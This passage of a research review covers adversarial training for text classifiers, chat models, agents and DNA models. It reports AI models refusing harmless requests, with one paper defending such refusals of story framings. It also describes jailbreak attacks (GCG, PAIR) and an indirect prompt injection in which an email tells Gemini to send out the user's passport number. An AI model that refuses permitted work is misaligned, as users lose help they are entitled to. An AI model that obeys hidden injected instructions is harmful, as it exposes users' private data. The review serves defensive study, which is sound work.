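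Independent tests gave much worse results. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) found in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* that 38% of the changes introduced grammatical errors. When they tightened the limits on the attacks to match human judgements of meaning and grammar, the success rate fell by more than 70 percentage points.

In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) concluded that 96% to 99% of successful attacks do not preserve meaning. They showed people single substitutions with a few words of context and asked whether the meaning had survived. Only 24% of TextFooler's substitutions passed. Most attacks change several words, and the researchers counted an attack as valid only if every change passed. At 24% each, two changes would both pass about 6% of the time, and three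 would all pass about 1.4% of the time. Averaged over the actual numbers of changes, around 4% of TextFooler's successful attacks were valid.

That standard seems too strict for judging a classifier. Changing "dull" to "slow" alters what a review says about a film, but the review is still negative. The more relevant test is whether people would still give the text the same label. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) ran this test in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* with 378 participants and nine attacks on sentiment classifiers. With two possible labels, guessing would be right 50% of the time.

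| Texts | Share that people labelled correctly |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 88.8% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% |
| BAE (also takes substitutes from BERT) | 55.4% |
| All nine attacks | 71.9% |

Dyrmishi and colleagues stress that human readers put 28% of the altered texts in a different class from the original. The readers also mislabelled 11% of the unaltered texts, so the attacks account for about 17 percentage points. The effect varies widely between attacks. For TextFooler, the mislabelling rate is not significantly different from the rate for unaltered text, so its success rates on sentiment tasks are probably close to accurate. BAE's examples are so often ambiguous or reversed in meaning that its success rate is a poor measure of the classifier's robustness.

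Participants also recognised 60% of the altered texts as computer-altered. That matters for fake news or phishing, which have to convince a reader, but a classifier should still label such texts correctly.

Substitutions that change a text's meaning can harm training as well as testing, because the altered text keeps its old label. Yoo and Qi trained a second version of their model with substitutes from BERT instead of the synonym list. Clean accuracy then fell on all four datasets, by 0.5 points on Yelp and up to 2.4 points on SNLI. They suspect that many of the altered texts no longer matched their labels. If so, training on wrong labels causes part of the apparent trade-off between accuracy and robustness in text.

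Hauser and colleagues also argued that the attacks succeed largely because they produce unfamiliar text, and supported this with a defence that involves no attack. During training, they replaced the important words in each text with randomly chosen related words, favouring the less similar ones. On Yelp, TextFooler's success rate fell from 90.5% to 29.8%, while clean accuracy fell only from 97.3% to 97.1%. On AG News, a set of news articles, the success rate fell from 85.0% to 52.4%, and clean accuracy rose slightly.

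A further step, which classifies eight randomly altered copies of each text and combines the results, brought the attack success rate below 5%. That figure is less reliable because it seems to come from testing whether the extra step corrects existing adversarial examples, not from attacking the full system with a method designed for it. Randomised image defences have often failed against attacks designed for them.

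### The accuracy cost in recent work

Studies from 2025 and 2026 still report results on clean text ranging from a small gain to a large loss. *Robust Biomedical Publication Type and Study Design Classification with Knowledge-Guided Perturbations* (2026) found that adversarial training slightly improved a medical-paper classifier's performance on clean text, raising its F1 score to 0.671. The 2026 work on text scoring also found that many forms of adversarial training improved average performance on clean inputs, though the improvement was less clear for reward models, which score other models' answers.

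*Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Arabic Language Models* (2026) reports that adversarial training lowered the clean accuracy of five Arabic language models by roughly 1–2% and increased their training time by 25–40%. The models became more robust overall, but attacks that altered diacritics (the small marks added to Arabic letters) or swapped in similar-looking characters remained highly effective.

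Filters for toxic comments lose the most clean accuracy. *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025) trained BERT and RoBERTa on three clean texts for every adversarial one. On Jigsaw, a standard set of online comments, this lowered clean accuracy by 6.1 points for BERT and 10.9 for RoBERTa. Switching off two attention heads (components that relate words to one another) in each network protected at least as well and lowered clean accuracy by no more than 0.6 points. On ToxiGen, another toxicity dataset, the mixed training was the best defence tested, raising accuracy on adversarial texts by 45.3 points for BERT and 58.9 for RoBERTa.

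The proposed explanation is that the Jigsaw classifiers depend on a few vulnerable heads, which retraining disrupts, while the ToxiGen classifiers spread the computation across more heads. Gradient-based adversarial training with ε fixed at 1.0 collapsed on Jigsaw but remained stable on ToxiGen. Miyato and Zhu reported gains with ε tuned to each task, so a developer who uses one value for every dataset may not get the same gains.

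## Chat models and agents: resisting hostile prompts and the cost in needless refusals

Testers can count a text classifier's wrong labels, but a chat model writes free text, and most requests have many acceptable answers. Researchers therefore specify a kind of behaviour rather than one correct answer. The model should refuse harmful requests or offer something safe instead, however the attacker words the prompt. An agent, which is a chat model that can use tools such as email, should finish its user's task and ignore instructions that an outsider has hidden in the material it reads.

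An attack on a chat model succeeds if the answer gives real help with the harmful request. People cannot read all the answers, so another language model usually judges them. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) collected 510 harmful behaviours and trained a judge to recognise compliance. The judge counts any clear attempt to comply as a success, even computer code that would not run, so that a model is not rated safe merely because it is incompetent.

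A model that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero, so researchers also test whether models are still useful, using several tests in place of clean accuracy. MMLU contains multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, and MT-Bench scores conversational answers out of 10. XSTest measures how many of 250 harmless prompts a model answers. The prompts resemble harmful ones, for example by using the word "kill" in a question about stopping a computer process.

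### R2D2: searching for hostile prompts during training

Mazeika and colleagues also proposed R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense), which applies the adversarial training loop used for image classifiers to chat models. Its attack, GCG, adds a string of tokens (words and word fragments) to a harmful request, then uses gradients to repeatedly swap tokens so that the model is more likely to begin a compliant answer. On a model with 7 billion weights, finding one such prompt took 20 minutes on an A100, a data-centre GPU. At that rate, generating eight new prompts for each of R2D2's 500 weight updates would take about 1,300 GPU-hours.

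R2D2 instead keeps a pool of 180 hostile prompts and goes on improving them as the model changes:

1. Draw eight prompts from the pool and run five GCG steps on each against the current model.
2. Compute the loss on these prompts and on ordinary conversations, and update the weights.
3. After every 50 updates, reset a random 20% of the pool.

This took 16 hours on eight A100s, or 128 GPU-hours. The loss has three terms:

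$$\underbrace{-\log\big(1-f_\theta(t\mid x)\big)}_{\text{away}}\;\underbrace{-\,\log f_\theta(r\mid x)}_{\text{toward}}\;+\;L_{\text{ordinary}}$$

Here x is the hostile prompt, t is the harmful text that the attack tries to produce, r is a fixed refusal, and f is the probability the model assigns to a text after the prompt. The first term is 2.3 when the model assigns the harmful text a probability of 90%, and 0.1 when it assigns 10%. The second term rewards the refusal. The third is the usual training loss on UltraChat, a collection of harmless conversations. Without it, the model can learn to refuse every prompt.

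Mazeika and colleagues applied R2D2 to Mistral 7B. GCG attacks on the resulting model succeeded 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% for attacks on Llama 2 7B Chat, then one of the most robust open models. The improvement was smaller against attacks unlike GCG, such as PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request in ordinary prose.

They concluded that R2D2 preserved general performance because it scored 6.0 on MT-Bench, compared with 6.5 for Mistral 7B Instruct. But they had also named a closer baseline, Zephyr 7B, which has the same starting model and a similar training recipe. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, later measured 7.28 for Zephyr and 5.74 for R2D2, a loss of about 1.5 points instead of 0.5.

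### Perturbing embeddings and activations

Xhonneux and colleagues avoided the slow search for words by shifting the embeddings of the prompt's tokens, as FreeLB had done for classifiers. For Mistral 7B, each embedding could move by up to 5% of the average embedding length. Finding these shifts takes ten gradient steps, which push the model towards one particular harmful answer, whereas PGD on images only pushes it away from the right one.

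Their first method, CAT, uses the same three kinds of loss term, with a simpler away term, log f(t | x + δ), where δ is the shift. This term has no lower limit, so the model can keep reducing it by making the harmful answer less likely. In early experiments, the term tended to dominate training until models stopped answering harmless requests. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore capped the away and toward terms and used seven ordinary conversations for every harmful prompt. R2D2's away term levels off at zero, which should be safer, but in their experiments it gave a worse balance between robustness and usefulness.

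Their second method, CAPO, needs no ordinary conversations. It compares the model with a copy from before training, f₀:

$$\Big(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2,\qquad h=\log\frac{f_\theta(r\mid x+\delta)}{f_0(r\mid x)}-\log\frac{f_\theta(t\mid x+\delta)}{f_0(t\mid x)}$$

With β = 0.25, the loss is lowest at h = 2, where the odds of the refusal against the harmful answer are about 7.4 times what they were in the original model. The loss rises again at larger h, so training does not push the model to make refusals as likely as possible.

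The saving in computation is large. The table counts each run of the model, and each gradient computation, as one pass:

| | R2D2 | CAT | CAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes per hostile prompt | 2,570 | 20 | 20 |
| Seconds per weight update on one A100 | 1,568 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Weight updates | 2,000 | 780 | 360 |
| Passes in the whole training | 165.6 million | 0.23 million | 0.55 million |

Xhonneux and colleagues put the saving at a factor of at least 299, assuming 2,000 weight updates for R2D2. Mazeika and colleagues report 500 updates, which would reduce the factor to about 75 for CAPO and 177 for CAT. Running times for CAT and R2D2 differ by a similar factor. At 3.2 seconds per update, CAT takes about 42 minutes on one A100, compared with 128 GPU-hours for R2D2.

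Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, perturbed the model's activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. They expected inner layers to represent a prompt more abstractly than its tokens do, so training there would do more to remove the harmful behaviour itself. In Llama 2 7B, they combined embedding attacks with PGD at four layers spread through the network, each with its own budget. The training loss again had toward and away terms. To keep Llama 3 8B helpful, they penalised any difference between its predictions and the original model's on UltraChat. This generally worked better than mixing in ordinary training.

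Latent adversarial training used about nine times as many passes as plain refusal training, and R2D2 used 6,558 times as many. But R2D2 needed only about 36 times as many GPU-hours as latent adversarial training, probably because a GPU can test many of GCG's candidate prompts at once.

Real attackers can only send text, but most of the robustness carried over to text attacks. CAPO lowered GCG's success against Gemma 2B by 52.5 points, while the same fine-tuning without the embedding attack lowered it by only 2.5. An embedding attack with no size limit still broke every model, which suggests that the gains did not come from gradient masking. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes theoretical work on why robustness carries over. It also describes MixAT, a newer method that adds some real hostile prompts to the shifted embeddings without taking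 much longer.

### What the usual benchmarks missed

Xhonneux and colleagues tested models before and after training with 40 harmful requests and 40 harmless ones:

| Model | MMLU | MT-Bench | Harmless requests answered | GCG success | PAIR success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 60.3% | 7.28 | 100% | 75% | 87.5% |
| R2D2 | 61.7% | 5.74 | 42.5% | 0% | 60% |
| Zephyr 7B with CAT | 56.7% | 5.51 | 99% | 5% | 10% |
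| Phi-3-mini | 69.4% | 8.14 | 97.5% | 25% | 40% |
| Phi-3-mini with CAT | 67.3% | 7.39 | 65% | 5% | 40% |
| Phi-3-mini with CAPO | 67.2% | 7.53 | 90% | 0% | 0% |

R2D2 scored higher than Zephyr on MMLU but refused 23 of the 40 harmless requests. Evaluators usually run MMLU without the chat template, the markers that show where the user's message begins and ends. Real conversations always include these markers, and R2D2 had learned to refuse when they were present. ARC, a set of science questions that the paper also used, cannot detect refusals because it only compares the model's probabilities for the listed answers.

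With the template switched on, R2D2 refused 308 of 5,700 MMLU questions. Zephyr with CAT refused 217, although it had answered nearly all of the 40 harmless requests, so that small test understated needless refusals for this model too.

Most of the harmful requests used in training were commands, and R2D2 seems to have learned to react to the imperative form. It refused "Tell me a story" but answered when the user politely asked whether it could tell one. MT-Bench uses the chat template but contains few such commands, which may be why R2D2 still scored 5.74 on it.

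In its own paper, the latent method reduced GCG's success against Llama 3 8B from 19.7% to 0.9% and PAIR's from 8.9% to 3.3%, while the model's MMLU score fell only slightly, from 63.8% to 61.3%. The model still answered 99.8% of harmless requests that GPT-4 had written in the style of the harmful ones. But in *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026) found that the released model answered only 52.8% of XSTest prompts, compared with 80.0% for the original model.

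XSTest is harder, but the way refusals were counted may also matter. Sheshadri and colleagues searched the answers for stock refusal phrases. That method could easily miss indirect refusals, which made up 115 of the model's 117 refusals on XSTest. Their judge for harmful answers, by contrast, counted too many. They estimate that, for some attacks, most of the successes it counted were false positives, so the true attack success rates may be lower.

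### Chat models in 2026

Models that had learned to resist GCG and PAIR still failed against ordinary-looking prompts of kinds absent from their training. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) attribute this to the narrow range of training prompts. Their method, DAT, starts with harmful answers. For each answer, a diffusion language model, which can fill in any missing part of a text, writes many different prompts that might lead to it. DAT then applies the embedding attack to those prompts.

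To measure the worst case, Hu and colleagues count a model as failing on a harmful request if any of five attacks works, much as AutoAttack does for images. For Llama 3 8B, this any-attack success rate was 88% with CAT, 94% with the latent method, 77% with MixAT and 36% with DAT. All four trained models answered between 44% and 46% of XSTest prompts, while the original model answered 66.0%. DAT was therefore much more robust than the other methods, with about the same drop in XSTest prompts answered.

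More varied training prompts helped, as extra images had on CIFAR-10. When Hu and colleagues generated 16 prompts per harmful behaviour instead of one, the diffusion-based attack's success rate fell from 54% to 22%, while the model still answered around 40% of XSTest prompts.

Akhondzadeh and colleagues found another weakness in the DAT version of Qwen2.5-14B, a Chinese open model. It had learned to start its answers with one stock refusal. When the researchers made it continue from the first eight tokens of a compliant answer, its direct refusals disappeared. It seldom gave harmful help, but it usually stopped or produced repetitive nonsense. A toward term with a single fixed refusal teaches a model to start with a refusal, but not to refuse after it has started to comply.

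Their own method, adversarial self-distillation (ASD), has no fixed refusal. The model writes an answer to the hostile prompt. A frozen copy of the model sees the original request, without the attack, and computes its own probabilities for the next token at every point in that answer. Training pulls the attacked model's probabilities towards the copy's. Since the attacked model often begins by complying, it gets corrections in the middle of harmful answers too. The full loss is

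$$L = L_{\text{harmful}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{harmless}}$$

The second term makes the same comparison on ordinary prompts, where both copies see identical text, so it keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour. In a one-round test, Llama 3 8B answered 75.6% of XSTest prompts with this term and none without it.

The October 2026 results give the current position for these two open models:

| Model and training | Any-attack success | XSTest prompts answered | MMLU |
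|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, original | 100% | 84.0% | 78.9% |
| DAT | 44% | 50.0% | 77.3% |
| ASD | 14% | 31.2% | 78.2% |
| DAT, then ASD | 1% | 35.2% | 75.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, original | 100% | 80.0% | 63.8% |
| Latent adversarial training | 96% | 52.8% | 61.9% |
| DAT | 47% | 42.4% | 63.1% |
| ASD | 8% | 44.0% | 63.3% |

ASD lowered Qwen's MMLU score by only 0.7 points, but it lowered the share of XSTest prompts the model answered by 52.8 points. A developer who checked only MMLU would see almost no loss. The model refused 68% of prompts that harmlessly use a word with a second, violent meaning, up from 8%, and 92% of requests for definitions, up from none. Some refusals were partial. When asked how to end a Python process, the model called the request inappropriate but then gave the commands.

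XSTest exaggerates the effect on everyday use because every prompt in it is chosen to look suspicious. If one ordinary request in a hundred resembled an XSTest prompt, ASD would add needless refusals to about 0.5% of requests. But R2D2 refused even "Tell me a story", so needless refusals aren't always limited to prompts that look suspicious.

Figures from different papers are hard to compare. Hu and colleagues report an any-attack success rate of 18% for DAT on Qwen, while a later paper reports 44%. Most of the difference comes from the PAIR attack, which never succeeded in the earlier test but succeeded 35% of the time in the later one. The original Qwen model also answered 74.8% of XSTest prompts in one paper and 84.0% in the other.

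Other 2026 papers disagree on whether needless refusals can be avoided. *CHASE* (2026) trains a model against an attacker that uses reinforcement learning to rewrite harmful requests. The trained model answered more than 60% of prompts in factual XSTest categories but only 24% of those with figurative language, and it refused most harmless requests framed as games or stories. *CHASE* defends refusing such requests as sensible because real attacks often use the same framings, but this rule can also block people who only want help writing a story.

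*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compared 21 models and found almost no correlation (−0.03) between needless refusals and compliance with harmful requests. Airavata refused 40.7% of harmless requests and still complied with 11.7% of harmful ones, so a model that refuses often isn't necessarily robust. But the comparison doesn't show that a model can become more robust without getting worse at something else, because the 21 models differ in many other ways. When Xhonneux and colleagues varied the attack budget and β on a single model, greater robustness clearly came with lower MMLU scores.

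Teaching a model to reason about what the user wants may help it resist hostile prompts without refusing harmless ones. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) trains models to reason through the unsafe readings of a request without letting those readings determine the answer. It reports fewer needless refusals than an earlier reasoning-based method, and better resistance to attacks on the reasoning itself.

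### Gemini and instructions hidden in emails

Google has published the most detailed account of adversarial training in a deployed agent, *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025). In the paper's scenario, a user asks Gemini to summarise an email from an attacker, who has hidden an instruction in it, such as to send the user's passport number to an outside address. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection. The attacker does not control the user's request or the rest of the conversation, and does not know the private information. The attack counts as successful only if Gemini calls a tool to send the correct information.

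The attacker must also find one text that works in many conversations. Shi and colleagues optimised each text on one set of invented conversations and tested it on 500 others. In every scenario, at least one of three automated attacks succeeded more than 70% of the time against Gemini 2.0 without defences, and finding an effective text cost less than $10.

They made the training data for Gemini 2.5 in three steps:

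1. Write varied conversations with different tools, user requests and kinds of private information.
2. Use the automated attacks to find hidden instructions that work, then have a language model turn them into thousands of variants.
3. For each successful attack, generate a safe answer by adding a warning to the prompt. Keep only answers that ignore the hidden instruction and complete the user's task.

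Google then trained Gemini on these examples with ordinary fine-tuning and added reinforcement learning. The safe answer is the finished summary, so the training does not directly reward refusals. The model also generates the answers itself, which keeps them close to its usual style and lowers the risk that training makes it worse at other tasks.

Shi and colleagues then ran the attacks afresh against Gemini 2.5. The training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool. TAP and Actor-Critic write their instructions in ordinary language, while Beam Search adds random tokens:

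| Tool and attack | Success against Gemini 2.0 | Success against Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Email, TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email, Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email, Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar, TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar, Actor-Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar, Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

The attacks' average success rate fell from 89.4% to 42.1%, so they succeeded about half as often. Google describes this as a reduction of about 47%, but that figure is the drop in percentage points. The average fell equally for both tools, which suggests that the training was not tied to particular tools. But a real attacker would choose the best of the three attacks, which still worked 94.6% of the time on the calendar tool.

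The model looked much more robust against old attacks. The success rate of 1,799 prompts optimised against Gemini 2.0 dropped from 92% to 18%. Shi and colleagues say they would have overestimated the model's robustness without adaptive attacks. Even their adaptive tests used the same attack algorithms as the training, so they provide little evidence about unfamiliar methods.

The report also argues that adversarial training need not make a model worse at ordinary tasks. It cites Gemini 2.5 Flash's score of 1392 on LMArena, a leaderboard based on people's preferences between chatbot answers, which matched other top models. This score rules out a large loss in general ability but not a modest one. There is no score for a Gemini 2.5 trained without the adversarial data, and people comparing chatbot answers would rarely notice an agent ignoring a legitimate instruction, such as a request in an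 email that the user wanted carried out. The missing baseline also makes it hard to isolate the effect of adversarial training on robustness, because Gemini 2.5 differs from 2.0 in many other ways. Shi and colleagues think Gemini 2.5's greater skill at following instructions made it easier to attack with ordinary language.

A simple warning in the prompt not to reveal private information did more against TAP in the calendar scenario, reducing its success to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0 and to 6.2% on the adversarially trained Gemini 2.5. But the warning can get in the way when users want an agent to pass on private details, for example to book a flight. Shi and colleagues recommend adversarial training only as one layer of protection, alongside limits on what the surrounding software lets the model do.

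OpenAI takes a similar approach with the agent in its Atlas browser, which clicks and types on the user's behalf. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker trained with reinforcement learning. According to ITPro, the company continually trains new versions of the agent against its best attacker, focusing on attacks that still work. OpenAI nevertheless compares prompt injection to scams and, according to Fortune (2025), says the problem is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

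## Genomics: the experiments with adversarial training so far

DNA models, like chat models, read strings of symbols, but nobody can tell by reading an altered DNA sequence whether it still does the same thing. The symbols are nucleotides, the chemical units of DNA, written as A, C, G and T. In a gene, each group of three nucleotides, or codon, specifies one amino acid, the building block of proteins. A promoter is a stretch of DNA near the start of a gene that controls when the cell begins to read the gene. In DNA methylation, a cell attaches small chemical groups to some nucleotides, which can silence genes without changing the sequence.

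Researchers train classifiers to find promoters, methylation sites and similar features from the sequence alone. Some have used adversarial training to make these classifiers more accurate or easier to interpret, and others to make them robust. Few have reported both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack, so the trade-off between them is much less clear than for images.

### Three ways to alter a sequence

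Nucleotide substitution replaces single letters. There are 900 ways to change one letter of a 300-letter sequence, and about 400,000 ways to change two. An attack tries many of these changes and keeps those that most affect the model's answer.

A codon attack replaces one codon, or three letters, at a time. Several codons can specify the same amino acid. GAA and GAG both specify glutamic acid, and CTT and CTG are two of the six codons that specify leucine. The sequences ATG GAA CTT and ATG GAG CTG therefore encode the same piece of protein. Biologists call a codon swap synonymous if it leaves the protein sequence unchanged.

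The back-translation attack rewrites a whole gene at once. It translates the DNA into amino acids, then converts them back into DNA, choosing anew among the codons that encode each amino acid. It is named after a text attack that translates a sentence into another language and back.

In *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces*, Kuleshov, Nikishin and colleagues (2021) used synonymous changes to attack classifiers that distinguish mouse exons, the gene segments that carry a protein's instructions, from exons with half their nucleotides randomly changed. The attack tries every allowed swap, keeps the few most damaging versions of the sequence, and continues from each. It lowered an LSTM's accuracy from 94.6% to 8.9% by changing 9–10% of the nucleotides. A simpler search that followed only one version at a time lowered accuracy to 12.3%.

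They then trained the LSTM on shifted embeddings, using the method Miyato and colleagues had developed for film reviews. When they reran the attack against the new network, accuracy was 33.9%, almost four times as high as before. Clean accuracy was 94.7%, which means the network classified about ten more exons correctly in a test set of 10,000, a gain that could easily be due to chance. The attack still succeeded on about 64% of the exons the network had classified correctly, compared with 91% before. The altered genes encode the same proteins as the originals, so their labels are more trustworthy than those in most later studies.

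Kuleshov and colleagues attribute such attacks to chance correlations. In a finite dataset, some words appear more often in one class by luck. A classifier learns to rely on them, and an attacker can then swap in a synonym with a misleading association. They call a word or other symbol spurious if the logarithm of the ratio between its frequencies in the two classes exceeds a threshold γ. With V uninformative symbols, each making up a share p of the D symbols in the dataset, the expected number of spurious ones is about

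$$V\left(1-\Phi\left(\frac{\gamma}{\sigma}\right)\right),\qquad \sigma^2=\frac{1}{D}\left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose a dataset of 5 million words includes 10,000 rare words that appear about five times each. With γ = 0.5, σ is 0.45 and about 1,300 of the rare words are spurious. But there are only 64 codons, so in 5 million codons each appears tens of thousands of times. Then σ is about 0.004, and a difference of 0.5 practically never arises by chance.

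The explanation therefore fits text much better than DNA, unless the classifier relies on longer and rarer combinations of codons. It seems more likely that the classifier relies on a real difference between the classes. Mouse genes use some synonymous codons more often than others, and randomly changing half the letters would weaken that preference. Kuleshov and colleagues also allow for real associations of this kind.

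### Better predictions and clearer explanations

Biologists often want to know which nucleotides a network relies on, because these may reveal how a gene is controlled. Attribution methods score each nucleotide's importance, but the scores are hard to check on real DNA. Koo, Qian and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Neural Networks are More Interpretable for Genomics*, used synthetic DNA, where researchers can decide which patterns determine the label.

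Deeper networks generalised better to new sequences, but their importance scores were less interpretable. Adversarial training made the scores significantly more interpretable, especially with small datasets. Regularisation and random noise also made them more interpretable, so adversarial training may have helped partly by reducing overfitting, as it probably did with handwritten digits.

*iDNA-ABF* (Jin, Yu and colleagues, 2022) used adversarial training to improve the prediction of methylation. The model takes a sequence of 41 nucleotides and predicts whether the middle one is methylated. It reads the sequence twice, once as overlapping groups of three nucleotides and once as groups of six, using networks pretrained on DNA. During training, the researchers also shifted the embeddings of these groups, as Miyato and colleagues did with words. The paper's formula shifts them against the gradient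 of the loss, which would make the task easier. This is probably a mistake in adapting Miyato and colleagues' formula, which uses the log-probability of the correct label instead of the loss.

Accuracy was higher with adversarial training than without it on 14 of 17 datasets covering three types of methylation in several species. If the method made no difference and the datasets were independent, a result at least this good would happen less than 1% of the time. Test loss also stayed lower with adversarial training late in training, when the normally trained model had begun to overfit.

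They call this robustness, but their main experiments don't include altered sequences, so the results show better generalisation but don't establish resistance to attack. *Interpretable Multi-Scale Deep Learning for RNA Methylation Analysis across Multiple Species* describes using the same training technique on RNA, also to prevent overfitting.

Gene activity is easier to attack than DNA because its values are continuous, and FGSM and PGD can change them directly. In *Adversarial training improves model interpretability in single-cell RNA-seq analysis*, Sadria, Layton and Bader (2023) trained networks to identify a cell's type from the activity of its genes. They began with 2,700 simulated cells of nine types, on which a normally trained network was 98.2% accurate.

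There is no standard limit on perturbation size, ε, for such data. Sadria and colleagues looked for a value that clearly lowered accuracy but left the overall arrangement of cells recognisable in a two-dimensional map. Values between 1 and 1.2 did both, while 3.2 visibly distorted the map. This is a weak test of whether perturbed cells still match their labels, because the map can look intact even if some cells have come to resemble another type.

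The researchers added 2,700 adversarial cells to the original ones and retrained the network. Accuracy under attack rose from as low as 30% to almost 100%. They describe using the normally trained network to make the adversarial cells. Unless they also reran the attack against the retrained network, the near-perfect figure may only show that it had learned to handle the old attack. The article doesn't report clean accuracy after retraining, so it can't be compared with the original 98.2%.

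The evidence on interpretability is stronger because the simulation had 65 key genes chosen in advance. Sadria and colleagues applied six attribution methods to each network and combined the results. The adversarially trained network recovered more of the key genes for almost all cell types. On real cells from the developing mouse hippocampus, 50 of the 59 top-ranked genes had a known role in the relevant cell type or in neuronal development. For the real cells, however, they compared the network with a standard statistical test of gene activity rather than with a normally trained network, so the result does not isolate the effect of adversarial training.

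### Three DNA language models under attack

Genomic language models learn from large amounts of unlabelled DNA, and researchers then fine-tune them for particular tasks. In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness in Classification tasks using DNA Language Models*, Yoo, Shin and colleagues (2024) attacked three of them: DNABERT-2, GROVER and the much larger Nucleotide Transformer. The two tasks were detecting promoters in 300-letter sequences and identifying which of nine drug classes a microbial gene gives resistance to.

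Nucleotide substitution was the most damaging attack, and DNABERT-2 was the most vulnerable model. With adversarial training, accuracy fell more slowly as the attacks ran longer or changed more of the sequence. The abstract's claim that adversarial training improves both robustness and classification accuracy is only partly true. After adversarial training, GROVER and DNABERT-2 started from lower accuracy than the normally trained versions and overtook them only as the attack continued. Only the Nucleotide Transformer was more accurate from the start.

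This is the same trade-off as in images, with one exception. Yoo and colleagues suggest that the Nucleotide Transformer benefits from its size and its ability to handle long sequences, which would fit the finding that larger image networks lose less clean accuracy. But it differs from the other models in architecture and pretraining as well as size, with 2.5 billion weights compared with about 100 million in each of the others. Each result comes from a single run, so small differences in clean accuracy could also be due to chance.

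The attacks were often too strong for the labels to be reliable. Yoo and colleagues let them change between 10% and 50% of a sequence. To see how much of the original remained, they searched for each altered resistance gene in BLAST, a tool that finds similar sequences in public databases:

| Share of the sequence altered | Still matched to the original species after nucleotide changes | After codon changes |
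|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93.1% | 92.6% |
| 20% | 70.4% | 86.0% |
| 30% | 16.3% | 75.8% |
| 40% | 1.4% | 46.2% |
| 50% | 0.5% | 13.0% |

At the larger budgets, a drop in accuracy is weak evidence of poor robustness, because many of the altered sequences may no longer be resistance genes. Attacks that ran for many rounds damaged the sequences even more. After ten rounds of any of the three attacks, fewer than 2% of sequences still matched the original species.

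Back-translation is a partial exception. A back-translated resistance gene encodes the same protein, so it should normally give resistance to the same drugs even if BLAST can no longer identify it. The paper's most convincing evidence is therefore that adversarial training helps against back-translation on resistance genes. The same argument doesn't apply to promoters, because cells generally don't translate them into protein, so keeping the amino acids a promoter would encode does nothing to preserve its function.

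For promoters, Yoo and colleagues instead checked the GC content, the share of letters that are G or C. Its correlation between original and altered sequences was 0.99 when 10% of the letters changed and 0.90 when half did. These high correlations don't show that the altered sequences kept the promoters' patterns, because randomly shuffling a promoter's letters would keep its GC content exactly the same and destroy nearly every pattern in it.

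Ordinary sequencing errors do much less harm than these attacks. Simulated errors lowered the Nucleotide Transformer's accuracy on promoters only from 88.9% to 86.1%.

### GenoArmory and protection against a single attack

Luo and colleagues compared several defences across five DNA models and 26 classification datasets, including promoters and the sites where proteins bind to DNA. Their benchmark, GenoArmory, uses PGD and two attacks originally developed for text, TextFooler and BERT-Attack, which replace the units that most affect the classifier. On undefended models, BERT-Attack removed 99.0% of the accuracy on average, TextFooler 94.7% and PGD 39.1%.

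The benchmark scores each defence by its "defence success rate". In the tables, the scores for undefended models equal 100% minus the attack success rate, which is the share of accuracy that survives the attack. An undefended DNABERT-2 model, for example, loses 92.37% of its accuracy under TextFooler and scores 7.63%. This does not match the paper's definition of the rate as the relative recovery in accuracy after the defence, which would give undefended models a score of zero.

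The averages over the five models are:

| Defence | Accuracy surviving TextFooler | BERT-Attack | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3% | 1.0% | 60.9% |
| Adversarial training on TextFooler examples | 37.1% | 1.2% | 75.6% |
| FreeLB | 33.3% | 2.0% | 77.0% |
| ADFAR | 49.8% | 7.3% | 69.9% |

Training on TextFooler examples helped most against TextFooler, but the gains varied widely between models. The score rose from 11.55% to 84.19% for HyenaDNA, the smallest model, but only from 7.63% to 20.97% for DNABERT-2. Under BERT-Attack, DNABERT-2's score rose only from 3.77% to 4.06%, and HyenaDNA still lost more than 99% of its accuracy. Text classifiers had shown a milder version of the same pattern.

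FreeLB, which trains on shifted embeddings, did slightly better against PGD. Luo and colleagues write that adversarial training on TextFooler examples was less effective than FreeLB against TextFooler, but in their table it was more effective on four of the five models.

ADFAR did best against both text attacks. It combines adversarial training with random substitutions and a detector of suspicious inputs. Because it relies partly on randomness, it may not keep its lead against an attack designed specifically for it.

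The tables of defence results leave out clean accuracy, so these scores don't show how the defences affected it. The omission also makes the scores hard to interpret. Suppose adversarial training lowers a model's clean accuracy from 90% to 60%, and the model gets 50.5% right under attack. It keeps 84% of its new clean accuracy, which looks robust, but only 56% of the original. A reader can't tell whether HyenaDNA's 84.19% comes with a similar loss of clean accuracy.

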